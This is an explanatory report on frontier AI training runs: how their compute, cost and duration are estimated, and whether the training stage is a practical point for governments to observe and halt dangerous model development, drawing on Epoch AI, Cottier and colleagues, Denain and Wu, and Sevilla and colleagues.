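# The cost and duration of frontier AI training as a basis for intervention

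## What a training run is and why its size matters to governance

A training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It uses a large body of data, or practice on tasks, to set the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A frontier model is among the most capable models when it appears, or among those that took the most computation to train. Its training run occupies a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Many writers on AI governance argue that outsiders can observe and stop a project of this size more easily than the research that comes before it or the use that comes after. Their field is called compute governance, where "compute" means the amount of calculation a task uses, or the hardware capacity to perform it.

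### How a training run works

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called weights, make up nearly all of a model's parameters. A language model trains on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the network processes a batch of tokens and predicts each next token, and a formula scores how far the predictions are from the actual text. The training program then works backward through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. The process repeats with the next batch.

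A single chip would need more than a lifetime to complete a frontier training run, so developers divide the model and the data across a cluster, a set of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one run. The chips exchange results at every step, and a fault in one can halt the rest.

Reflection AI, a company that develops open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run), documented such a run in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Pre-training, the first phase, took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia chips and used 23.8 trillion tokens. The published settings imply about 50 million tokens per step and about 470,000 steps, each lasting two or three seconds. Reflection counted 103 recoveries from breakdowns, and a typical restart took about an hour to bring the cluster back near full speed.

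Developers can recover from such failures because they save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which the run can resume. Reflection saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every ten minutes. On a smaller cluster of 504 chips, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 523 checkpoint events in 55 days. Stopping and restarting is therefore routine in training, and a developer forced to halt a run loses little finished work as long as the latest checkpoint survives.

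Pre-training teaches a model to predict large amounts of data and has traditionally been the largest phase. For leading models it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions.

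These phases are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest. Reflection's main reinforcement learning campaign ran for about four weeks on some 10,500 chips, more than twice the chip-days of Beam's pre-training, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as moderately compute-intensive. About 80% of those chips generated attempts, which is inference, and the rest adjusted the parameters, so a training run can include a large amount of inference. A "final training run" covers the pre-training and post-training of the released model but not the earlier experiments, which can be extensive. For example, Reflection tested its design choices on a ladder of smaller models before committing the full cluster.

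### Measuring a run

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a rate, the number of such operations per second. There are two common ways to estimate a run's total. One starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the six. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the forward pass, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, which gives 2 × 3. The other estimate starts from the hardware:

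training FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak calculating rate that the run achieves. Chips lose the rest mainly while waiting for data from one another.

The two methods give similar estimates for Beam. The model has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them on any one token, so the first formula gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the second, hardware-based formula, Reflection reports a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, an average utilisation of 18% and productive work during 77% of the 21.9 days. This gives about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 10% of the first figure. *EngGPT2* (2026) also uses the hardware-based method, for a smaller model. It adds up the phases of training, gets 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, and concludes that the model falls well below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in European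 Union law.

Frontier runs are far larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 150 times as much as Beam's pre-training. As a standard case, suppose a run of that size uses Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s, at 35% utilisation. It would need about 401 million chip-hours, which would cost about $802 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in about 167 days. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a utilisation target above 40%, but Beam's pre-training reached 21% in steady operation. At 21%, the hypothetical run would need two-thirds more chip-hours.

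### Why runs have grown

Developers have kept increasing compute because doing so has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found mathematical relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. A company can therefore train small models and extrapolate from their results to get a fair idea of how well a much larger model will perform before paying to train it. Scaling laws are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can improve suddenly.

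Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips explain only part of this growth, since computing power per dollar has doubled every two to two and a half years. Developers have made up the difference with larger clusters and longer runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds, however, that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

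### Compute as a target for governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for compute governance by comparing the inputs to an AI model: compute, data, algorithms and human talent. According to the paper, four properties make compute the easiest of these to govern.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in big buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can decide who uses it, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends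 on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Once a paper or dataset is public, anyone can share it, and removing the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control what people work on. Sastry and colleagues rate each input and the finished model as follows.

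| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a frontier developer. The summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, acknowledges that this naturally raises concerns about bias and calls such suspicion healthy.

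A larger difficulty is that the four properties describe hardware, whereas the claim about training concerns one use of it. Sastry and colleagues accept that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts, and that some facilities could be underground or inside other industrial sites. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) are more confident in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, a version for policymakers, where they write that the tens of thousands of chips required for advanced training "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously".

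### What counts as an intervention point

Writers in this field use "intervention point" loosely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies it to families of policy, such as limits built into chips or a global registry of compute, and Sastry and colleagues treat every stage of a model's life as a possible point of intervention. A stricter definition makes the claim about training testable. An intervention point is a moment at which an outsider meets four conditions:

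- Knowledge: the outsider can learn of the project while there is still time to act.
- Means: the outsider has a practical way to interfere, such as control over power, network access or the supply of chips.
- Authority: the law, a treaty or a contract entitles the outsider to use those means.
- Effect: the action changes the outcome, and does more than move or briefly delay the project.

The information and the power needed to intervene often belong to different parties. An analyst with satellite images may know about a cluster but have no power over it. A cloud company can switch off a customer's chips but may have no reason to suspect the customer. A regulator may have full authority but no information. Effect is the easiest condition to overlook. For example, if a developer can copy the latest checkpoint to a cluster abroad, an order to shut down the first cluster may achieve very little.

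### The argument in six premises

According to the argument for acting at the training stage, a government or group of governments that wants to prevent or delay a dangerous model has its best opportunity during the training run. The argument rests on six premises. Some can be only partly true and still support a weaker conclusion, but the argument fails if outsiders cannot observe runs at all or cannot stop them.

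1. A frontier model needs a very expensive run. It is not enough that leading developers spend a great deal. There must be no cheap route to the same capability at the same date, whether through better methods or through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The cost must also be high enough to keep the number of possible developers small.

2. The run lasts long enough to act on. This compares two durations. The time from the first reliable sign of a run to its completion must exceed the time that outsiders need to notice it, confirm what it is, reach a decision and carry it out. Warning that comes before the run, for instance while the data centre is under construction, would help.

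3. Outsiders can observe it. They must be able to establish that a particular cluster is training a model, roughly how large the run is and who is responsible, either from outside signs or from reports by developers and cloud companies. Most proposals assume that frontier training takes place in centralised, identifiable data centres, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

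4. Someone can stop it, and stopping it works. Some authority must have both legal power and practical control over the cluster, in whichever country it stands. The halt must then hold. The developer must be unable to resume elsewhere from a checkpoint, and no rival may soon complete an equivalent model.

5. Other stages are harder to observe or stop. Training has to compare well with research, release and use. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment alone would not prevent the most severe harms. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, thieves can steal the weights, and a model may do great damage through one small use, or inside the company that built it. The premise also has to survive comparison with earlier moments, such as the sale of the chips.

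6. This will stay true long enough to matter. The first five premises must hold until governments have built the institutions to use them, and through the period in which dangerous models might appear. Better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the compute behind any fixed level of capability. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably still come from a few large developers while scaling continues to pay. That reply carries weight if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, and less if it lies in a fixed capability that many groups will eventually be able to afford. The premise also requires that training stay concentrated in large clusters and remain a main source of capability. On the first point, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that continued progress in distributed training could erode the detectability of frontier runs within a decade.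 On the second, *Beyond Training* (2026) holds that a focus on training made sense when training compute was the dominant determinant of capability, and that governments now need rules for inference as well.

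## What a training run costs

The argument for acting at the training stage starts from the premise that a frontier model needs a very expensive run. Published figures for a single model can differ by a factor of twenty, mainly because writers use "cost" for four different quantities:

- Amortised cost is the part of the hardware's purchase price that an analyst charges to one run, according to how long the run uses the hardware. Estimates usually add the electricity.
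- Rental price is what a cloud company would charge for the same chips over the same period.
- Purchase price is what the owner pays for the whole cluster before training starts.
- Research cost is what the developer spends on the programme behind the model, including experiments, failed attempts and models it never releases. Some estimates include salaries.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had an amortised training cost of $40 million and that the purchase price of the hardware was $800 million. The figures differ because the final run used up only about a twentieth of the hardware's value, and the hardware then remained available for other work. The amortised cost is the better guide to a model's economics, while the purchase price roughly indicates how much capital a new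 entrant would need. The choice between them can also matter legally, since some laws apply only above a dollar amount.

### Renting the chips

The rental price is the easiest of the four to estimate, because it requires only the run's compute and three facts about the hardware. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

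The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour. Dividing the run's total operations by this number gives the chip-hours, and multiplying those by the price per chip-hour gives the cost.

At 35% utilisation, an H100 completes about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The standard run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes 401 million chip-hours and costs $802 million at $2 per chip-hour. A developer that rents 100,000 chips completes the run in 167 days and pays $4.8 million a day.

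The price and the utilisation are both uncertain, and the estimated cost is sensitive to each. The table shows what the same run would cost under other assumptions.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.40 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.81 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $843 million | $1.12 billion | $1.69 billion |
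| 35% | 401 million | $602 million | $802 million | $1.20 billion |
| 40% | 351 million | $527 million | $702 million | $1.05 billion |

Denain and Wu assume a price between $1.50 and $3 and, for pre-training, a utilisation between 15% and 35%. The cost of the run varies almost fivefold across those ranges. They treat the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles, so the most extreme combinations are unlikely. They chose a low utilisation range because the Chinese companies they studied used the H800, which has the same peak rate as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips.

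Prices depend partly on contract terms. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term commitments at prices well above those of comparable multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing. A developer that needs a large cluster at short notice may therefore pay much more than one that booked years ahead.

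Number precision and reinforcement learning also affect the cost. Developers can train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which lets a chip do more operations per second. At the 8-bit peak rate that Denain and Wu use, the standard run would cost about $525 million if utilisation stayed at 35%. Reinforcement learning raises the cost because a large share of it is inference, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a tenth of the standard run's operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the total would rise by a quarter, to about $1 billion. As developers shift compute towards reinforcement learning, a run's cost can grow faster than its FLOP count.

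The FLOP count is often itself an estimate. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. An error of that size would put the cost of the standard run anywhere between about $365 million and $1.8 billion. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a rough check against a developer's statement. Epoch AI's method puts its training compute at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $58 million at the standard case's price and utilisation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the model's training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

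### Owning the chips

When a company owns its cluster, the hardware cost of a training run depends on the cluster's value before the run and how much of that value the run used up. Cottier and colleagues calculated this from 142 prices for 24 kinds of hardware. They estimated production costs for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. They included the servers around the chips and added 23% for the network that joins the servers into a cluster.

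AI hardware loses value mainly because better hardware replaces it. Cottier and colleagues assume that its value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves about 72% after one year. Their formula for the amortised cost is approximately:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and the annual depreciation rate is 0.32 (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). Electricity is calculated separately, from the chips' power draw, the cooling overhead and the price per kilowatt-hour.

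If the 100,000 chips in the standard run cost $40,000 each, including their share of the servers and network, the cluster costs $4 billion. If the run begins a year after the purchase, the cluster is worth about $2.9 billion at the start and loses about 15% of that, or $430 million, over the 167 days. Electricity adds about $40 million before cooling, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and 1.25 kilowatts per chip. The amortised cost is about $470 million, less than 60% of the rental price for an identical run.

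Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap in real models. Their estimates from cloud prices were about twice as high on average as their amortised estimates. Cloud prices tend to overstate what leading developers pay, because these companies mostly own their hardware or negotiate private deals. The two methods give much closer results for growth. Among models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they were released, the amortised cost rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and the cloud price rose 2.5-fold. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose costs are less certain, the amortised cost rose about threefold a year.

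One version of the paper bases the main growth rate on 41 models. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, uses 45 models and reports the same 2.4-fold rate.

Chips made up 44% of the average amortised cost of hardware and energy, other server components 29%, the cluster network 17% and energy about a tenth. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware for roughly half to two-thirds, and energy for only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are the least certain. Cottier and colleagues took contributors' names from each model's research paper, assumed most of them worked between 5% and 80% of full time, and estimated their pay from salary websites. Much of the staff cost was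 equity, and excluding it lowers the staff share to between 19% and 33%.

### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

Cottier and colleagues projected from GPT-4's $40 million training cost that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Amodei said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

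Costs have since risen a great deal, but less than projected. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the amortised cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses the same database, finds that the cost of the most expensive run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, adjusted for inflation. That implies a cost of about $400 million, whereas growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced about $740 million. A tenfold rise over those 40 months is a doubling every year, which is at the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' confidence interval.

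By this measure, the database contained no billion-dollar run six months before the forecast's date. It could have missed one, because it has cost estimates for only some models, and a company can train a costlier model without publishing enough for anyone to estimate its cost. The result also depends on how cost is measured. If rental prices are about twice amortised costs, a $400 million run would cost about $800 million to rent, close to the standard case. A modestly larger run, or one with lower utilisation, would cost more than $1 billion to rent.

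### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that competed with leading American ones, and reported that its training had cost $5.576 million. That figure measures something different from the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies were spending, but many commentators compared the two and concluded that frontier training had become cheap.

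DeepSeek's figure is a rental price for the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s by an assumed $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The report says the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and the purchase of the 2,048-chip cluster, which would have cost about $80 million at the standard case's $40,000 per chip. It also leaves out the cost of training another DeepSeek model, specialised in reasoning, whose outputs V3 learned from during post-training.

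Within those limits the figure is plausible. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as Reflection's Beam and about 1/150 of the standard run. At the standard run's price and utilisation, that much compute costs $5.3 million, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported for pre-training, so the run's small size explains its low cost.

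DeepSeek-V3 still casts doubt on the premise that a frontier model needs an expensive run, because the model was so capable for the compute it used. Its final run is more fairly compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei says cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, than with any company's annual budget. DeepSeek's run cost several times less than Sonnet's, and part of the difference could be due to the falling cost of a given capability.

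### The research behind the final run

Developers seldom disclose how much of their computing goes into experiments, but Denain and Wu estimated it for three companies. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. The other two, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For each model these two had released, Denain and Wu estimated the compute of the final run and converted it to dollars with the rental formula. Because a company pays for a model's development months before release, they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

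| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went to small-scale experiments, the generation of artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

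These percentages are imprecise. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run probably cost between $5 million and $51 million, according to Denain and Wu. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's total covers computing services it bought but omits its own hardware, so its true share may be lower. The percentages also measure spending, and final runs perform a larger share of the operations because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even with these uncertainties, final runs took less than half of the spending on research compute at all three companies, which differ greatly in size and work in two countries.

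Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller research overhead, putting total compute for a model's development at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Denain and Wu's shares imply a multiple of 4 to 10. The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues counted the work that led to one model, mostly before 2024, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on research compute in a year.

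If the standard run had the same relation to its developer's research as the final runs in this sample, the research compute behind it would cost between $3.6 billion and $8.4 billion. The four meanings of cost then give very different prices for one run:

| Meaning of cost | Standard run | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | About $470 million | Chips bought at $40,000 each, one year before the run |
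| Rental price | $802 million | $2 per chip-hour |
| Purchase price of the cluster | About $4 billion | 100,000 chips at $40,000 each |
| Research compute | $3.6 billion to $8.4 billion | Final run takes 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute |

By the time a final training run begins, the developer has already paid for most of the research and learned which methods work. A government order to stop the run would leave that knowledge intact, and repeating the run elsewhere would cost a fraction of the original programme.

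Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can avoid much of the experimentation by learning from publications and rumours, or by training on the outputs of a leading model. This implies that such companies spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leading companies do. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu regard three companies as too few to settle the question.

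### Company budgets

A run like the standard case is now a small expense for the largest developers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 million a day, so the run's $802 million equals roughly a week of that spending. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the run would use about six days of that budget.

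These totals include the chips that serve customers, so they overstate what companies spend on building models. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 expenses, which relies on press reports, assigns $4.1 billion of the $9.7 billion total to research and training, and $2.7 billion to inference. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of it went to serving customers. Compute took 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter, according to TMTPost, and 58% in the third, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

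Data centres cost much more than the training runs inside them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The standard run's 100,000 H100s would draw about an eighth of a gigawatt before cooling. An eighth of the $38 billion is nearly $5 billion, which is reasonably close to the $4 billion assumed above for the hardware alone. Annual operating costs are only about 2% of the upfront cost, so an owner who has to halt a run saves little money, while the idle chips continue to lose value.

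### Who can afford a run

At the end of 2025, five companies each had several times the computing capacity that the standard run requires. Epoch AI measures their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Its central estimates range from 615,000 for SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, to about 1.7 million for OpenAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in between. The companies divide this capacity among research, training and serving customers, but even SpaceXAI could have used the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for one run and kept five-sixths of its capacity for other work.

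Smaller developers would have difficulty paying for the standard run. By Epoch AI's count, MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, including salaries and the cost of serving customers. Z.ai spent about as much in six months. The rent for the standard run is more than two and a half times MiniMax's figure.

A developer can rent a cluster instead of buying one. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Renting spreads the cost over time, but suppliers of very large clusters often want multi-year commitments. For example, Quartz (2026) reported from SpaceX's filing that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Two months of those payments would be enough to pay for the standard run three times.

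Investors have so far supported such commitments. When Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Its purchase and lease commitments were larger still, at $895.4 billion, and that total leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A company with these obligations depends on continued revenue growth, and a fall in investor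 confidence could reduce the number of frontier developers without any government action.

The price of the final run is a weaker barrier to newcomers than the rest of the programme. Many large companies and national governments could afford $802 million. To spend it well, a newcomer would also need access to about 100,000 advanced chips for several months, engineers who can keep them working together, and either billions of dollars' worth of its own experiments or a way to learn from someone else's.

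## How long a training run lasts

The case for intervening during training depends on the run lasting long enough for outsiders to respond. Recorded runs for the largest models mostly took about three months, and an economic argument puts the longest sensible run at somewhat under a year, but neither figure is a minimum. A developer with the money and chips for the standard run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can choose, within limits, how quickly to finish it.

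### Where a run begins and ends

Duration means elapsed time, not chip-hours. Epoch AI counts every phase from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but excludes time spent on an earlier published model the developer built on. Its database has a duration for only 558 of 3,731 models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces a transparency index's guidance for developers to report both elapsed time and hardware hours. Developers must also state what the period covers, since some include the safety testing that follows training.

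The measured length of a training run can depend heavily on which phases are counted. Pre-training of the small model in *EngGPT2* took about 23 days. Training on longer texts then took 20 hours, an intermediate phase took 7 days, and post-training took about 10 days. The total is about 41 days if there were no gaps between phases. Post-training used under 2% of the chip-hours but took about a quarter of the time, because it ran on a small part of the cluster. At a larger scale, the main reinforcement learning campaign for Reflection's Beam lasted longer than its pre-training.

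Frontier developers keep training models after releasing them, which makes the end of a run even harder to define. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 had the same loss of 0.279, while their scores on a general index of capability rose from 130 to 140.5. The equal losses are consistent with a developer pre-training once and then improving the result for months, though they do not prove that the three shared one pre-trained model.

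Developers may also resume pre-training itself. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, infers from the published losses that OpenAI and Anthropic probably do this, and that some released models are intermediate checkpoints. If so, such a model's "run" could mean either the latest few weeks of training or all training since the original pre-training began.

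A model's release date is a poor guide to when its training ended. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released by early December. A regulator who waits for an announcement therefore learns of a run well after it has finished.

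### Recorded durations

Epoch AI has compiled training times for notable models since 2010. The table shows the six language models on that list trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, with four smaller ones for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
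| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
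| EXAONE 4.0 | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

The six largest training runs all took between 89 and 104 days, although their compute differed by a factor of more than thirty. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but took slightly less time, because xAI used far more computing power at once. At the standard case's 35% utilisation, training Grok 3 in that time would have required about 130,000 H100s.

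The longest runs in the table were for much smaller models. Falcon-180B took twice as long to train as Llama 3.1-405B, with a tenth of the operations. A long run can therefore be due more to a small cluster than to a large amount of computation. DeepSeek-V3 had one of the shortest runs, at about 57 days on 2,048 chips, based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported.

Evidence on how long the frontier models of 2026 took to train is indirect. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less, 凤凰网 reports. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Nesov points out that the largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the standard utilisation would take 33 days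 on 100,000 H100s, or 90 days on about 37,000. McCandlish did not give the size of the clusters, so his statement does not establish how long the runs lasted.

### The longest sensible run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why training a model for years, though possible in principle, would usually be a mistake. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a rival who starts later with better ones can overtake a run that began long before.

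Their model begins with a developer that has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants the most computation possible by a deadline T. The developer buys the chips and starts training at time S. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially at rate g, from a starting value H₀. The total computation per dollar by the deadline is then:

F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting improves the chips but leaves less time to use them. To find the best start, Sevilla and colleagues differentiate F with respect to S and set the result to zero:

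H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

The bracket must equal zero, so the best length, T − S, is 1/g. A short delay gains a proportion g per year from better chips and loses a proportion 1/(T − S) per year from the shorter run. At the best starting date, the two cancel out.

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, which gives g = 0.28 and a best length of about 3.6 years for a training run. Anything else that improves while the developer waits adds its own rate to g, including better methods, which let each operation achieve more, and rising budgets, which buy more chips.

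| What improves while the developer waits | Sum of growth rates | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Budgets have less effect if a developer can add chips during a run. The developer can start at once and spend new money as it arrives, so it has no reason to wait for a larger budget. Methods are harder to change halfway, and chips added later have to work with the methods chosen at the start. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which chips can be added but methods stay fixed, which gives a limit of 10.2 months on the length of a run.

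Epoch AI updated the calculation in 2025 with faster progress in methods. It assumed that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year and that computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold:

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.715 years, or about 8.6 months

The 90% confidence interval for the limit runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and most of that width comes from uncertainty about how fast methods improve. Epoch AI puts that rate between twofold and sixfold a year. With nothing else changed, the limit would be about 12 months at the lower rate and less than 6 at the higher one. A newer estimate for chips has much less effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the gain in performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which lowers the limit only to 8 months.

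The 2025 update leaves out rising budgets because Epoch AI believes that developers can, with engineering effort, add new chips during a run. The case from May 2026 suggests that leaving them out makes the limit too long. With the 2025 inputs and the budget growth that Sevilla and colleagues assumed in 2022, its formula gives a limit of about six and a half months.

### When durations might stop growing

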